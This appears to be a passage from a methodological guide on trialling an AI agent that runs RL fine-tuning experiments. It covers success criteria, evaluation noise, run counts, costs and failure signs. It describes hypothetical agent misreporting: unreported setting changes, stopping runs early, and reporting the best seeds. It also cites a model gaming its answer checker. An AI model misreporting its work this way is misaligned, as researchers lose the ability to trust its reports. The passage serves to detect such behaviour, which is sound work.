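1. The three models trained for correctness score at least 7 points above the untrained model on average.
2. Each of them scores higher than every format-only model.
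3. All six runs use the planned settings, and the agent's report agrees with the logs.

The 7-point threshold is the published gain of 11.5 points minus an allowance for noise. If runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of three has a standard error of 1.2, and two standard errors are about 2.3 points. Chaudhry found that evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its test score by up to 2.3 points. Subtracting both leaves 6.9.

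An agent could meet the first two criteria and fail the third. For example, it might get 79% after doubling the number of answers per problem without reporting it. The trial would have failed even though the model is good, because the researcher needs an agent that runs the experiment it was given.

### Noise from the test questions

A small test can hide a real effect or create a false one. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. For a model with 20% accuracy, the standard error is

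$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{30}} \approx 0.073$$

or about 7 points. A model that solved six of the 30 problems could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 6% to 34% on problems of this kind. With Chaudhry's 300 test problems, the standard error at 67.3% is 2.7 points.

Sampling adds more noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated the same models repeatedly and found that scores on small tests such as AIME 2024 varied by 5 to 15 points depending on the random seed. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluations. Averaging reduces the noise from sampling answers, but AIME 2024's 30 problems are still a small sample of mathematics.

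### How much RL runs vary

Training also adds noise, because the training seed can affect the order of the problems and the answers the model samples. The model therefore learns from different data in each run. An agent that evaluates one trained model three times still has results from only one training run.

Some studies find little variation between training seeds. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), scores from GRPO runs had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for both a 1.5-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter model. Each score is an average over six mathematics tests, with 32 answers per problem, which removes much of the evaluation noise. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on code, and under 0.5 for a 32-billion-parameter one. Three runs of a 4-billion-parameter model in *WinDOM* (2026) differed by less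 than a point on each of three tests, although all three started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint.

Other papers found much more variation between runs. In *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), scores from three GRPO runs had standard deviations of 5, 6 and 12 points on three kinds of task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), which of two reward functions worked better for a 0.8-billion-parameter model depended on the seed, so a researcher who ran each one once could have reached either conclusion.

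The same recipe can vary much more between runs on some data than on other data. Chaudhry's three runs on mixed problems had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but three on easy problems ranged from 70.0% to 77.7%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Three runs give only a very rough estimate of this variation. If scores follow a normal distribution, an observed standard deviation of 0.5 is consistent with a true one of up to about 3.

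### How many runs a comparison needs

Verma gives the standard formula for the number of runs needed per condition:

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here, σ is the standard deviation between training runs and Δ is the difference the researcher wants to detect. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. If σ is 4 points and Δ is 5 points, the formula gives 2 × 16 × 7.84 / 25, or about ten runs per condition.

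| Standard deviation between runs | Runs to detect 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 points | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 points | 63 | 10 | 3 |
| 5 points | 98 | 16 | 4 |

The smallest numbers are too optimistic because the formula assumes the researcher knows the standard deviation. A single run can't provide that, so three runs per condition is a sensible minimum. That should be enough for the trial, where the expected difference between the rewards is about 15 points.

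The length penalty might change accuracy by only 2 points. If runs vary by 2 points, detecting that would take 16 runs per reward function, or 32 in total. At 9 hours each, they would use about 290 GPU-hours. The effect on answer length may be easier to measure. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with different seeds, and accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change the study tested. But the average length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words.

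Using the same seeds for both conditions sometimes makes the difference between them more stable than the separate scores. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, a new method beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on three shared seeds at the smaller model size, while the separate scores varied much more. An agent shouldn't assume this will happen when deciding how many runs to do.

All six training runs may use the same program, so they don't test how reliable the agent is. That requires fresh sessions in which the agent starts over. Three successes in three sessions would still be consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%, and ten in ten with one as low as 74%. Repeating only the first stage is a quick way to learn more, because each attempt takes at most three hours and covers most of the coding.

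### What the trial costs

Rank and colleagues estimated PostTrainBench's costs in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $600 to $750 in API fees for 28 runs, or $21 to $27 each. An H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour added $25 to $30 for a ten-hour run, bringing the total to about $46 to $57 per run.

The later Athanor campaign, which used Claude Opus 5.5, provides a more recent figure. Its four agents cost $1,074 over 104 hours, or about $2.60 per agent per hour. If the rest of the $11,800 paid for its 32 GPUs, each cost about $3.20 an hour. These rates are close to the March ones:

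| For the full 55 hours of the trial | March 2026 rates | Athanor rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | $138–165 | $177 |
| Agent | $118–147 | $142 |
| Total | $256–312 | $319 |

The choice of agent can change the total cost considerably. GPT-5.2 in Codex CLI cost less than $35 for all 28 PostTrainBench runs, or under $1.25 each, and scored only 1.8 points below Opus 4.6. At that price, nearly all of the cost would be GPU time. The agent's cost also depends on how it waits for a job to finish, because reading the log every minute for nine hours uses many more tokens than waiting for a completion message.

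The 32-run length-penalty experiment would cost about $720 to $870 in GPU time at the March rates, if its runs took as long as Chaudhry's. A trial costing around $300 is a reasonable precaution before an experiment of that size, but may be excessive before one with only two short runs. For the smaller experiment, the first stage of the trial alone would catch many coding errors for under $20.

### Signs of failure

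A flat reward is the easiest sign to see, but the agent shouldn't react to it too quickly. Verma found that the reward could lag 50 to 100 steps behind the model's real progress, so ten flat steps mean very little. The agent should also check the share of silent groups and a separate validation score. If most groups are silent and validation accuracy isn't rising, the model is probably learning nothing. But a high share of silent groups can be normal late in training. In Chaudhry's mixed-problem runs, the share rose from below 30% to between 61% and 70% as the model mastered more of the problems.

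A collapse in the variety of answers shows up in the logs before it shows up in the reward. Verma describes entropy falling from about 0.4 to below 0.05 while the differences in reward within each group disappear. Reading the saved answers helps distinguish this collapse from success, because eight correct answers with different reasoning also have no differences in reward. Some loss of variety is normal. With 64 attempts per problem, Chaudhry's untrained model solved 98.0% of a set of 100 problems, and the models trained on mixed problems solved 96.3%.

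Gains that come only from better formatting are harder to see, and they depend on how the agent measures accuracy. The scores in the first table use greedy decoding, under which the format-only model did worse than the untrained one. With random sampling, the untrained model scored 42.5%, the format-only model 60.3% and the models trained for correctness 77.1%, so formatting alone could account for about half of the gain. In a more extreme case, *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes a run in which the model learned to add the units its answer checker required. Its score appeared to rise by 99% without any real improvement.

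The agent might stop early and write its report after only three of the six runs, or it might end a run at step 180 because the reward has levelled off. The researcher should check that every run reached step 300 and that the agent evaluated the last checkpoint each time, as Chaudhry did. Choosing the best checkpoint instead can give a different result. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents fine-tune models over five rounds, and the round with the best development score wasn't the last in seven of nine set-ups.

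A single lucky seed can look like a discovery. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new method with GRPO on AIME problems, using one attempt per problem:

| Seed | New method (%) | GRPO (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | −0.1 |
| 42 (main experiment) | 8.6 | 7.6 | +1.0 |
| 123 | 8.2 | 8.7 | −0.5 |

The new method scores higher only with the seed used in the main experiment, and its average lead is about 0.1 points, although it does better with all three seeds when the model gets 256 attempts. An agent could produce a similarly misleading result by running five seeds and reporting the best three, so the researcher should choose the seeds in advance and compare the agent's report with the job log.

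An agent that passes the trial can try a harder version with a planted fault. The researcher supplies a checker that rejects answers in bold, as Chaudhry's first checker did, and doesn't mention the problem. The reward may still rise as the model learns the accepted format, so the agent won't find the fault by watching the reward. It has to read the rejected answers and notice that some are right.
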